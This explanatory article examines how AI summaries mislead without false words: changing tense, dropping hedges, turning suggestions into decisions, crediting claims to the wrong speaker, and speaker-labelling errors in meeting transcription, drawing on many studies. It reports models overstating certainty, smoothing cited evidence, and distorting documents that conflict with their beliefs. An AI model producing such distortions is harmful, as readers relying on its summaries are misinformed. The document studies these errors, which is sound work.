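# Status and attribution errors in AI summaries that contain no false words

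## What a status or attribution error is

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from a longer text or recording (the source), such as a meeting transcript, a patient's record or a court judgment. Research on whether summaries agree with their sources has mostly focused on names, figures and events that the model made up. But a summary can mislead even when all its content comes from the source, by presenting last year's condition as current, a suggestion as a decision, or one person's claim as another's.

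A constructed example shows how little it takes. Three colleagues are talking about a help desk.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priya | Last year the help desk took nine days on average to close a ticket. |
| 2 | Tom | This year's figure isn't ready. |
| 3 | Lena | We could move the night shift to Leeds. |
| 4 | Tom | Lena's suggestion would probably save money, but I haven't seen the costs. |
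| 5 | Priya | Then the team can decide in March. |

A model turns this into two sentences:

> The help desk takes nine days on average to close a ticket. On Tom's suggestion, the team decided to move the night shift to Leeds, which would save money.

The nine days in line 1 are last year's average, but the summary changes "took" to "takes", which makes them the current average. It also omits Tom's warning in line 2. In line 3, Lena suggests an idea only as a possibility, but the summary attributes it to Tom, who only commented on it. The summary also leaves out the "probably" and the condition about costs from what Tom says in line 4. In line 5, the decision is postponed until March, but the summary presents it as already made.

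Yet every name, number, noun and main verb in the summary, including "suggestion" and "decide", appears somewhere in the transcript, so a checker that looked up each one would find them all.

### What a claim carries besides its content

Besides its content, a claim has someone who asserts it, a subject, a period for which it holds, and a degree of firmness. The summary above kept the content of Lena's line (a night shift, a move, Leeds) but changed who put it forward and how firmly.

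Computational linguists described most of these parts before language models wrote summaries. In *Are You Sure That This Happened?* (2012), Saurí and Pustejovsky separated an event from the stances people take on it. Participants and dates belong to the event, so a trip to the zoo with Max in April and one with Ivet in August are two events. Whether an event happened is a matter of perspective. They write each perspective as a triple ⟨s, t, f⟩, meaning that person s gives the event the value f at time t. The value combines a grade (certain, probable or possible) with a plus or a minus, and further values cover people who leave the matter open.

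One event can have several triples. In one of their examples, a speaker called Nelles accuses Germany of pretending that nuclear power is safe. The safety of nuclear power has the value "fact" for Germany and "negative fact" for Nelles, while the sentence's author stays uncommitted. A summarizer that extracts only "nuclear power is safe" copies the words correctly but omits all three positions. In *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), language models had to apply a similar scheme, in which the author's value is "unknown" for any event that the author merely reports.

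Status is broader than certainty. It is how the source presents a claim: as past or current, certain or suspected, proposed or decided, in force or replaced. Certainty explains only part of the error in Lena's line. Saurí and Pustejovsky put "propose" among the verbs that leave open whether an event is a fact, but a decision to move a shift next spring leaves the move nearly as open. A decision differs from a proposal because someone has committed to it. Laws and court rulings need a further distinction, between what is in force and what has since been replaced.

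A *status error* occurs when a summary repeats content from the source but changes its status. An *attribution error* occurs when a summary repeats content from the source but assigns it to the wrong speaker, author or institution, or applies it to the wrong person. Many papers use "attribution" to mean a source link, which is a pointer from a summary sentence to the passage that supports it. A sentence can have a correct source link and still name the wrong speaker.

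Deleting a single phrase can produce both errors. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, use the name "claim laundering" for cases in which "police said" disappears and the claim is stated as plain fact. In Saurí and Pustejovsky's model, a text's claims are attributed to its writer by default, so the deletion attributes the claim to the writer of the summary instead of the police, and presents it as more certain. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes the same loss in an AI agent's memory. The agent is told that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", stores that Alice was "elevated to administrator status", and later grants her access because of it. The damage starts with the loss of "someone said", although the example also involves a change in content, since "administrator" is more specific than "promoted".

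### Neighbouring errors

Invention is the easiest related error to tell apart from status and attribution errors. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) distinguished extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that the source does not contain, from intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material that it does contain. Later work has kept this distinction. One article in their study reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a party's nomination for mayor of London, and that his main rival would probably be Sadiq Khan. A system's summary included the words "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". London, the mayoralty and Khan were all in the article, but Khan's time in office was not. Status and attribution errors are mostly intrinsic, but the intrinsic category is broader and includes any faulty recombination of source material.

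Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, split that heading further for summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. In one case, a judge's ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate, but in the summary the judge "has allowed" it. In another, the summary stated an airline critic's opinion as fact. They counted both errors separately from extrinsic information. The distinction also matters in law. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes a case where a real judgment was cited correctly, but a litigant's rejected argument was presented as the court's conclusion.

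Omission is harder to separate, because most status errors also leave something out. The test is whether the claim itself is still in the summary. Dropping Tom's line 2 is an omission, while keeping the nine days from Priya's line but dropping "last year" is a status error. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) kept the two apart when they had people annotate 192 summaries of conversations between users and an AI assistant. In 29.7% of the summaries, at least one turn of the conversation was missing altogether. In 20.8%, there was "viewpoint distortion", meaning that the summary presented something a speaker said as established fact. They concede that this category is subjective and that such distortion may be acceptable in low-stakes settings.

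Park and colleagues also count omission, invention and claim laundering separately. They had three small commercial models summarize some 2,000 news articles, and had each summary judged by the two models that had not written it. On average, claim laundering appeared in 44.9% of summaries, selective omission in 43.7% and invented additions in 41.7%. These rates are uncertain. Claim laundering was common according to all three judging models, but the rate varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 24.5 percentage points.

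A summary can also be faithful to its source but false about the world. If Priya misremembered and the true average was eleven days, "last year the help desk took nine days" is still a faithful summary of what she said. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of automatic checkers on 11 datasets, adopts this strict reading and judges text only against its source, not outside knowledge. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which presents a clinical rubric, applies the same rule to a doctor's mistakes, so a model that repeats an implausible statement from the notes has not fabricated anything.

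Models do not reliably follow this rule. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models believe in one version and conflicts with it in the other. When asked for a plain summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to about 99% of the documents that agreed and 66.7% of those that conflicted. One failure among the tested models was writing "claims" or "alleges" where the source had "confirmed". This is also a status error, because it understates the source's certainty. It misinforms a reader who wants to know what the document contains, even if the model is right about the world. By the paper's standard, a model may object as long as it reports the claim intact and keeps its disclaimer separate.

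"The team decided" is a false statement about the meeting. The summary contains no false words only in the sense that each element of its content, taken singly, can be found in the source; the falsehood lies in how the elements are combined. Not every such recombination is a status or attribution error. "The help desk closed nine tickets in Leeds" also draws only on the transcript, but it is garbled, and Ramnath and colleagues have a separate category, "wrong linking", for mistakes of this sort. The boundary is not sharp, but the two terms fit where a reader who knows the source would still recognize the original claim and the change has affected its speaker, subject or status.

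### Copied sentences that mislead

Copying whole sentences is safer than rewriting them, as one would expect if the trouble lies in how elements go together, but it can still produce errors. An extractive summary consists of sentences, or parts of sentences, that a program copies word for word from the source. The clearest early evidence of errors in such summaries, now dated, comes from *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), which covered 1,600 summaries produced by 16 extractive systems from 100 English news articles. Four annotators, including two of the paper's authors, checked the summaries over about three months, with two people on each summary. They found at least one of five types of problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%.

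| Error type | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" points to something different in the summary than in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word points to nothing, or could point to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word such as "but", or a fragment of a sentence, joins the wrong neighbour and suggests a connection that the article does not make | 1.1% |
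| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or fragment lacks the neighbour it needs | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression or a very different tone | 4.9% |

One article explained that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of trash, and that "that's why" an Indian army team would go up to collect it. A system copied the sentence about the failures and the sentence about the army team but left out the trash between them. In the summary, "that's why" refers to the failures, as if they were the reason for the army team's trip. Another system joined a fragment about 200 dead climbers to a fragment about cleaning up, so the climbers seem to have died collecting trash. When the word that changes reference is "he" or "she", a true sentence about one person becomes a false sentence about another, which is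 an attribution error in the strict sense. All the summaries kept the article's order, so these errors didn't come from reordering true statements, which can also mislead.

Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce a summary that does not follow from the article, and together they affect at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, about 5%. Most of the other problems are of the incomplete types, which more often leave a reader unsure than misinformed. The headline figure of 30.3% should not be applied to current language models, because the systems tested ranged from a 2004 graph method to 2022 neural models, and the simplest method, which copies an article's first three sentences, had the fewest problems. The principle still applies, however. *StrucSum* (2025), which has a language model pick sentences from long scientific papers, identifies the same risks of coreference errors and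 misleading combinations.

### Terms for checking a summary

Zhang and colleagues sorted their five types partly by *entailment*, which many automatic checkers rely on. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Priya's line entails "the help desk took nine days on average last year" but not "the help desk takes nine days on average", so a perfect entailment test would catch that error. It would usually miss summaries with incomplete coreference or incomplete discourse, because these usually follow from the article even though they may mislead.

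A long sentence can be right in one part and wrong in another, which is why many checkers first split it into *atomic claims*, short statements that carry one piece of information each. The second sentence of the help desk summary yields at least four: Tom made the suggestion, the team made a decision, the decision was to move the night shift to Leeds, and the move would save money. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) applied the method to the summaries that Google shows with its search results and obtained 98,020 judgments on 7,491 of them, each with one of five labels: clear, vague, ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. (An "omitted" claim there is one that no cited page mentions.)

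Whether the error shows depends on how the text is split into claims. If a claim is shortened to "moving the night shift to Leeds", it matches Lena's line and the error no longer shows. People don't always split text the same way. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, gave three annotators the same 100 sentences from Israel's parliament, and all three agreed on the set of claims in only 65.

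An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to grade another model's output, for instance by marking each summary sentence as supported or unsupported. Accuracy varies between judges. For viewpoint distortion, Ramnath and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on summaries with the error and on those without it) of 78% for GPT-5 and 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLM judges are far better at recognizing faithful statements than unfaithful ones.

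Two numbers describe a checker's mistakes more exactly. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are right, and *recall* is the share of the real errors that it catches. Zhang and colleagues built a checker of their own, and for incorrect coreference it raised 32 alarms, of which 28 were right. Its precision was 28/32, or 87.5%. The annotators had found 60 such errors, so its recall was 28/60, or 46.7%. *F1* combines the two as a harmonic mean:

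F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 60.9%, while the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 67.1%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure, so a checker cannot get a high F1 by raising only a few safe alarms. Someone who has to rely on the summaries should look at recall first, because this checker missed 32 of the 60 errors, even though its alarms were usually right.

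## How summaries lose time and certainty

The help desk summary kept the nine days but lost the words that placed them in the past. Status is easy to lose because a claim's time and certainty depend on verb endings, small words and neighbouring text. These look like the obvious things to cut when shortening a text, since nouns, numbers and main verbs carry most of the claim's content.

### Where a source marks time and certainty

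These constructed examples show seven common markers and what shortening can do to each.

| Marker | In the source | After shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | The pump was leaking. | Leaking pump |
| Date | Until 2024, staff needed two signatures. | Staff need two signatures. |
| Section heading | Past problems: asthma, gout | The patient has asthma and gout. |
| Later correction | Page 2: The launch is on 4 May. Page 9: The launch has moved to June. | The launch is on 4 May. |
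| Hedge | The leak may come from the valve. | The leak comes from the valve. |
| Condition | If the grant comes through, we will hire two people. | The team will hire two people. |
| Question | Should we drop the Friday report? | Drop the Friday report. |

When a summary shortens a sentence to a label such as "leaking pump", it drops the verb and, with it, the tense. Hedges and conditions are in the same sentence as the claim, but other signs of its status can be farther away. A heading may apply to a whole list, and a correction may come pages later or in another document, as when an amendment replaces a contract term or a court overrules an old case. The old passage doesn't show that it no longer holds, so a model that works from that passage alone will report its content accurately but present it as current.

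A marker is probably easier to lose the further it is from its claim, but this is an inference. Researchers have measured the loss of tense and hedges by comparing sources with the models' summaries. The evidence on headings is a single reported case, which doesn't show how often the problem occurs, and the account of later corrections is based on how such documents work.

### Past results in the present tense

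Good evidence on tense comes from summaries of science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) had ten models write 4,900 summaries, 4,300 from abstracts and 600 from full medical articles. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the source texts came from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Two experts labelled the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalized. A third expert labelled 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and largely agreed with the first two.

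They looked for three kinds of broadened claim:

- A statement about a limited or counted group becomes a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category. One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option".
- A past result moves into the present tense. In a trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
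- A description becomes advice. An abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

Changing the tense or adding a recommendation alters a claim's status, while a generic statement mainly widens the claim's subject. These changes overlap because generic statements are in the present tense. For the four older models, the number of summaries that changed past tense to present equals the total number of newly broadened summaries under every prompt. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo changed past to present in 41 of 200 summaries and present to past in eight. New recommendations were rarer, appearing in three to six of 200 summaries.

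The study's best-known figure is that the worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. This is how many more summaries than original texts contained a generalized conclusion. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts already contained one, compared with 89 of the summaries LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote after a plain request for a summary, a difference of 69 percentage points. The range covers three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) and three prompts. For the Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

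Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's surplus rose from 26 to 67 points and ChatGPT-4o's from 45 to 60, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

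The comparison between models and people used 100 medical articles that specialists had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries (odds ratio 4.85). The specialists were writing for other experts, and a university press office might well generalize more than they did.

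### Whether broadening is an error

Some broadening may be part of a summary's purpose. In the essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that people read summaries to learn what a finding means, while abstracts are deliberately cautious. Scientists generalize much more freely in their discussion sections. On this view, a test that counts everything beyond the abstract's wording as an error cannot separate exaggeration from ordinary inference.

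Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They accept that generics can be justified and useful, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They judged summaries against the original text because someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text's authors concluded, and those authors may have avoided a broader claim for lack of evidence. The *Journal Watch* comparison also supports them because it shows that specialists could summarize the same articles without significant broadening.

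Abstracts also may not be so guarded. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, rate how strongly each section of articles in eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious section. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. The ratings come from one model, were not checked by a human, and concern how strongly results were stated more than how broadly. Still, a summary made only from an abstract may sound more certain than the full article even if the summarizer changes nothing.

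The objection is strongest for results like the coffee trial, because many readers would state its lesson as "does not increase" anyway and the exact year hardly matters. It is much weaker for the help desk, where the year is a large part of the information, and for advice that the source never gave. The counts therefore measure departures from a text's wording, only some of which mislead.

How much generics mislead also depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated research conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged generics to be more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings. A scientist who mentally adds "in the patients studied"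 may not notice that lay readers of a summary do not.

### Certainty in newer models

Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broadening did not reliably appear, though Grawitch calls the test anecdotal. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test of newer models, looks at certainty instead of tense. It had models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, one sentence at a time, and measured how often the new version sounded more or less certain than the original.

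In one case, a report offered chronic lung disease as one possible reason for extra space behind the breastbone. The model Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the reason. The table gives the results for the larger models on two of the tasks.

| Model | News version of a scientific finding: certainty changed | Of all news versions, more certain | Paraphrase of an X-ray sentence: certainty changed | Of all paraphrases, more certain |
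|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Models sometimes make findings sound less certain than the source does. In its news versions, GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Among journalists' own reports of such findings, 23.9% differed in certainty from the source, but the comparison is loose because the journalists had other information and aims.

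The model GPT-5.4 mini compared each pair of texts without being told which was the original. People find this task hard, and 129 annotators agreed with each other only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model's judgments were closer to the annotators' average than a typical annotator's were. Because the line between "same certainty" and "slightly different" is unclear, the direction of the results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

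Belem and colleagues also tested summaries of whole documents, rather than rewrites of single sentences, using five mostly smaller models. Among the claims that the summaries kept from scientific abstracts, 15% to 25% changed in certainty. Increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of the claims changed in certainty. They regard these figures as initial evidence because they have not yet validated the document-level method against human judgments.

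The sentence tests also show that brevity is not the only cause. A paraphrase need not be shorter than the original, yet between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings changed in certainty, and differences in length did not fully explain the changes. Style seems to play a part, since some models switched to the style of science news, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". The models' own beliefs about a finding did not predict the direction of the change. By contrast, Zahraei and colleagues found that models were less faithful to documents they disagreed with, but those documents were designed to contradict the models' beliefs.

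Instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the share of changed texts fell from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions and from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases. The instruction about certainty mostly balanced increases against decreases. The two studies found opposite results for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, which was associated with 76% lower odds of a generalized conclusion, but in the certainty tests the same setting raised distortion by 9% to 20%. A user who wants to preserve both tense and hedges therefore cannot rely on it.

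### Hedges in speech

People use some hedges mainly in speech. Lena's "we could" would look out of place in formal minutes, and a model that tidies up her sentence may remove the doubt along with the informality. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) counted conversational and formal hedges in the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Their conversational list includes the Japanese for "maybe", "might" and "I feel that", and their formal list includes the Japanese for "probably", "possibility" and "in some cases".

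In summaries by the model Qwen2, conversational hedges fell from more than 4% of all words to 0.9%. Formal hedges rose, but only to 0.5%, so most of the lost hedges had no formal replacement. Words about time also fell, from about 3.6% to 3.3%.

A lost hedge is not always a lost doubt, because the conversational list also contains an expression for "kind of", which speakers often use as filler. A broader word count found fewer expressions of certainty in the summaries as well as fewer tentative ones, so the summaries had not simply become more assertive. Word counts also can't show whether a surviving "possibly" is still attached to the right claim. The study establishes that spoken doubt mostly disappears, but not how many claims changed status as a result. Meeting assistants that overstate decisions may be making the same change, but this study of videos doesn't test that.

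Wake and colleagues also tried a method that picked out health-related sentences in their original wording, and found no statistically significant change in hedge rates. This fits the idea that rewriting removes hedges. However, in a sample of eight videos, the method found only 22.7% of the relevant sentences.

The loss of context led a second model, which had to label each video as real or fake, to miss more of the fakes. Of the 64 fake videos, it missed one when it read full transcripts, nine when it read the copied sentences and 32 when it read summaries. Changes in hedging can explain at most part of this increase. The summaries also lost emotional and social language and gained institutional and technical terms, which may have made dubious advice look respectable.

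### Merging and repeated rewriting

A summary often joins sentences that were far apart in the source. Suppose a technician writes on page 1 of a maintenance log that a valve failed in March, and on page 6 that the pump may fail by winter. Shortening this to "The valve and pump have failed" gives both failures the same verb, so the pump's possible failure takes on the tense and certainty of the valve's. This plausibly happens within single documents, and the help desk summary does something similar, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of joining sentences.

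*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures "smoothing" in reports that combine many documents. Smoothing means stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole supports. The study covered seven systems that search for sources and write long answers with citations. One answer, for example, favoured building images from sequences of tokens over a design centred on the image generator Stable Diffusion. A cited paper reported that people preferred its token-based model to a version of Stable Diffusion, but the token-based model scored lower on another test in the same paper.

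Their method collects evidence from the cited documents for and against each conclusion, and an LLM judge then scores the smoothing from 1 to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially overstated. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 were materially overstated by this measure, compared with 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. All three systems were current in 2026, so the problem persists in newer systems than those Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

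It is less clear whether merging causes the overstatement. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more (a correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance). But within any one system, the number of documents in a report had almost no correlation with smoothing (0.03). Differences between the systems therefore seem to matter more than the number of sources.

These errors can grow when one model's output becomes the next model's source. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. One possible reason for the difference is that the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words, so there were more to lose.

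Whole facts can disappear when AI agents discuss a question. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts about a contested question and a starting opinion. Over three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrote their own. The questions came from 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories, and GPT-5 had marked the facts that could change the answer. Although the agents had instructions to keep their facts as far as possible, between 22% and 72% of the facts GPT-5 had marked had disappeared from the whole group's posts by the end.

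One dilemma concerned someone who planned to stop reminding a boyfriend to renew his passport before a trip. An agent's opening post mentioned that the passport had expired in May 2018. The date was gone after one round and the passport after two, by which point the post discussed "repeated reminders" and boundaries in general terms.

The remaining facts were still true, but often no longer gave a fair picture. GPT-5 judged that the facts still mentioned by at least one agent would seriously mislead a reader in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories, up from 31.0% and 33.9% after the first round. Groups that kept fewer facts tended to leave a more misleading picture, but the correlations were moderate (−0.26 and −0.31), so the number of lost facts was only part of the problem. Wan and colleagues offer the loss of caveats, conditions and counterevidence as an explanation, but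 they did not count caveats separately from other facts.

Dropping a caveat that fills its own sentence is an omission, but it can also act as a status error because the claim it limited then looks firmer. Unlike summarizers, agents in a discussion argue and try to reach a view, which speeds up the loss of information. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents that only rewrote their own posts three times lost about 19% of the critical facts, while those that read one another's posts lost about 68%. The 19% figure is the better guide to what repeated summarizing might do.

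### Fixed slots

Many summaries have to fit a form. Anything a model enters in a field labelled "Diagnosis" or "Decisions" looks diagnosed or decided. A doctor's suspicion and Lena's idea about Leeds have no field of their own. The model must leave them out, add a qualification that the form does not require (and that a yes/no box has no room for), or enter them as if they were a diagnosis and a decision.

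This too is mostly inference, since measuring the effect would require comparing summaries of the same sources made with and without such fields. The closest evidence comes from an extraction task. Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions*, used four small open models to search the records of 10,066 patients in Calgary for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. They were looking only for clots that developed in hospital as adverse events, of which nurses who reviewed the charts had found 40.

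Their program cut each patient's notes into short pieces and selected those that seemed relevant, and the model then had to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". Most set-ups caught at least 87.5% of the real cases, but precision ranged from 6.8% to 16.8%, so about five of every six alarms were false even in the best set-up. This is largely because the condition is rare. With 40 patients who have lung clots and 10,000 who don't, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

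Cheligeer and colleagues report that false alarms most often occurred because models misread context, taking past events for current ones and suspected diagnoses for confirmed ones. In one record, the "History of Present Illness" section mentioned an earlier clot in a deep vein. A model took it as evidence of a current clot in the lung, although the notes indicated successful treatment and no recent clots. Other false alarms had different causes, such as confusion between pulmonary embolism and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). The paper gives no count for each type.

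The same misreadings probably occur in summaries, but the rates do not carry over, because the models were small, the condition was rare and a summary does not have to answer one yes/no question. A model that summarizes a long record must also find a mention of a clot and work out whether it is old, suspected or confirmed, and it may receive the record in pieces, with a heading in one piece and the diagnosis in another. More context helped the best-performing model in Calgary, Gemma, whose F1 score rose from 20.0% to 28.1% when it also received information from the discharge summary, which covers the whole hospital stay. But even if a model correctly reads a clot as suspected, the summary's format must have a place to record that.

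## How a claim ends up with the wrong person or source

The help desk summary credited Lena's suggestion to Tom even though every line of the transcript had the right name. Many sources, such as recordings, don't come with names. Software first has to transcribe a recording and identify the speakers, so a summary can repeat a wrong name from that earlier step. Written sources usually name people, but they often report claims at second hand, and a model can credit a claim to the broadcaster that reported it instead of the person who made it.

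### From recording to summary

Products divide the work differently, but it usually takes four steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How a claim can change owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Sound | Words with their times, cut into segments | One segment contains words from several people |
| Diarization | Sound and segments | Segments grouped by voice, such as "speaker 1" | Two voices share a label, or a segment joins the wrong group |
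| Naming | Voice labels, plus voice samples or other clues | A transcript with names or roles | A label gets the wrong name, and everything under it moves too |
| Summarization | The named transcript | A short text | The model credits someone who only commented on the claim, or the whole group |

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, traces a similar chain for ambient scribes, tools that draft a medical note from the audio of a consultation. Each step works only from the output of the previous one. A model that summarizes a transcript can't check the audio, so it has no direct way to detect a wrong speaker label. Kuhn points out that words can stay the same while being attributed to a different person, as when a doctor's question appears in the note as something the patient reported.

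Short turns are especially easy to misattribute. Live speech recognizers tend to split audio at pauses rather than at changes of speaker, so a quick reply can end up in another speaker's segment. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives an example from the AMI Meeting Corpus, a standard collection of recorded meetings. One participant offered to explain something, a second said "Yeah", and a third asked whether the code had proper annotations. The first participant then admitted that it had "a load of rubbish" in it. Google's speech recognizer put all four turns into one segment, and the next program attributed the whole segment to the second participant. A summary of that transcript could attribute the first participant's offer and admission to the second.

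A diarization system must also estimate how many people are speaking. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 systems that nine teams entered in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, two competitions in transcribing conversations recorded by distant microphones. The best systems all made a first estimate of who spoke when and then refined it, so an early miscount could cause further errors. If a system finds three voices in a meeting of four, two people's opinions may appear under one label from then on.

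The last step can blend opinions even when the transcript is perfect. From the help desk conversation, a model might write "The team felt that moving the night shift would probably save money." This keeps Tom's hedge but attributes his opinion to all three colleagues. Lena only raised the idea, and Priya said nothing about its merits. Blending is harder to avoid when speech recognition has merged several people's words into one segment, because the transcript then shows only one speaker.

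### Correcting speakers during a meeting

He and colleagues built a system that lets participants correct such mistakes during the meeting. Each person first records a few seconds of speech. The system converts each sample into a list of numbers, does the same for every new segment of speech, and picks the closest match. After every ten utterances, GPT-4o writes a short summary of what each person contributed. Someone who spots a mistake can say, for example, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model then finds the passage and changes the name. If the passage is 5 to 20 seconds long, the system also keeps it as another sample of Rosa's voice.

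To handle merged turns, a separate program estimates who spoke each word by comparing overlapping one-second stretches of sound with the voice samples. If at least 70% of the words in a segment seem to belong to one person, it leaves the segment whole. Otherwise it looks for the cut that brings each side as close as possible to a single speaker.

Suppose Tom speaks eight words of a ten-word segment and Lena speaks the other two ("I disagree"). Because 80% of the words are Tom's, the program leaves the segment whole, and her objection stays under his name. If Lena had spoken four of the words, Tom's share would have been 60%, and the program would have separated the two speakers. In the tests, the program also made at most one cut per segment, which was too few for the four turns about the code. After a further correction, the remark about the rubbish was still credited to the wrong person.

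The error analysis of eight meetings outside the final test showed that a correction can create new errors. In one meeting, a participant asked whether embossing a logo would cost money, and several others replied. The transcript credited the whole exchange to one of the people who replied. When corrected, the first version of the system reassigned the entire segment to the person who had asked about the cost, so that person also appeared to have said "that's a good idea". He and colleagues then told the model to move only the words that the correction mentioned. This credited the question to the right person, but most of the replies were still credited to the wrong one.

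Another error came from the summary, which reported that a participant had questioned the aesthetic effect of something. In the garbled transcript, that person said it would give "a slightly more aesthetic feel". The simulated correction was a request that the system credit the doubt to a colleague.

The main test covered 16 meetings with three or four speakers each. The table gives the share of speech time that each version credited to the wrong person.

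| Version of the system | Speaker error |
|---|---|
| Live transcript without corrections | 22.1% |
| With automatic splitting of segments | 17.3% |
| With splitting and changed names | 17.7% |
| With splitting and new voice samples | 12.6% |
| With all three | 10.4% |

The full system cut speaker error by more than half. The broader diarization error rate, which also counts missed speech and noise mistaken for speech, fell from 36.3% to 24.7%. Adding name changes to splitting alone did not help, probably because each correction moved only a short passage and some corrections were wrong. Most of the gain came from the new voice samples, which helped the system recognize people later in the meeting. The measure counts seconds of speech, so reassigning a short but important proposal to the person who made it barely changes the result.

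In the study, merged segments also accounted for more than two fifths of the original error. Even if every original segment had been given the best possible label, 9.5% of speech time would still have been credited to the wrong person, because one label cannot be right for several speakers.

GPT-4o simulated the users' corrections in this test and had access to the true transcript, whereas real people have to remember who said what while they take part in the conversation. When He and colleagues checked its corrections on the eight earlier meetings, 78.9% were right. They left overlapping speech out of the scores, and their starting system was weaker than other recent live systems, whose reported diarization error rates on AMI meetings are 20% to 30%.

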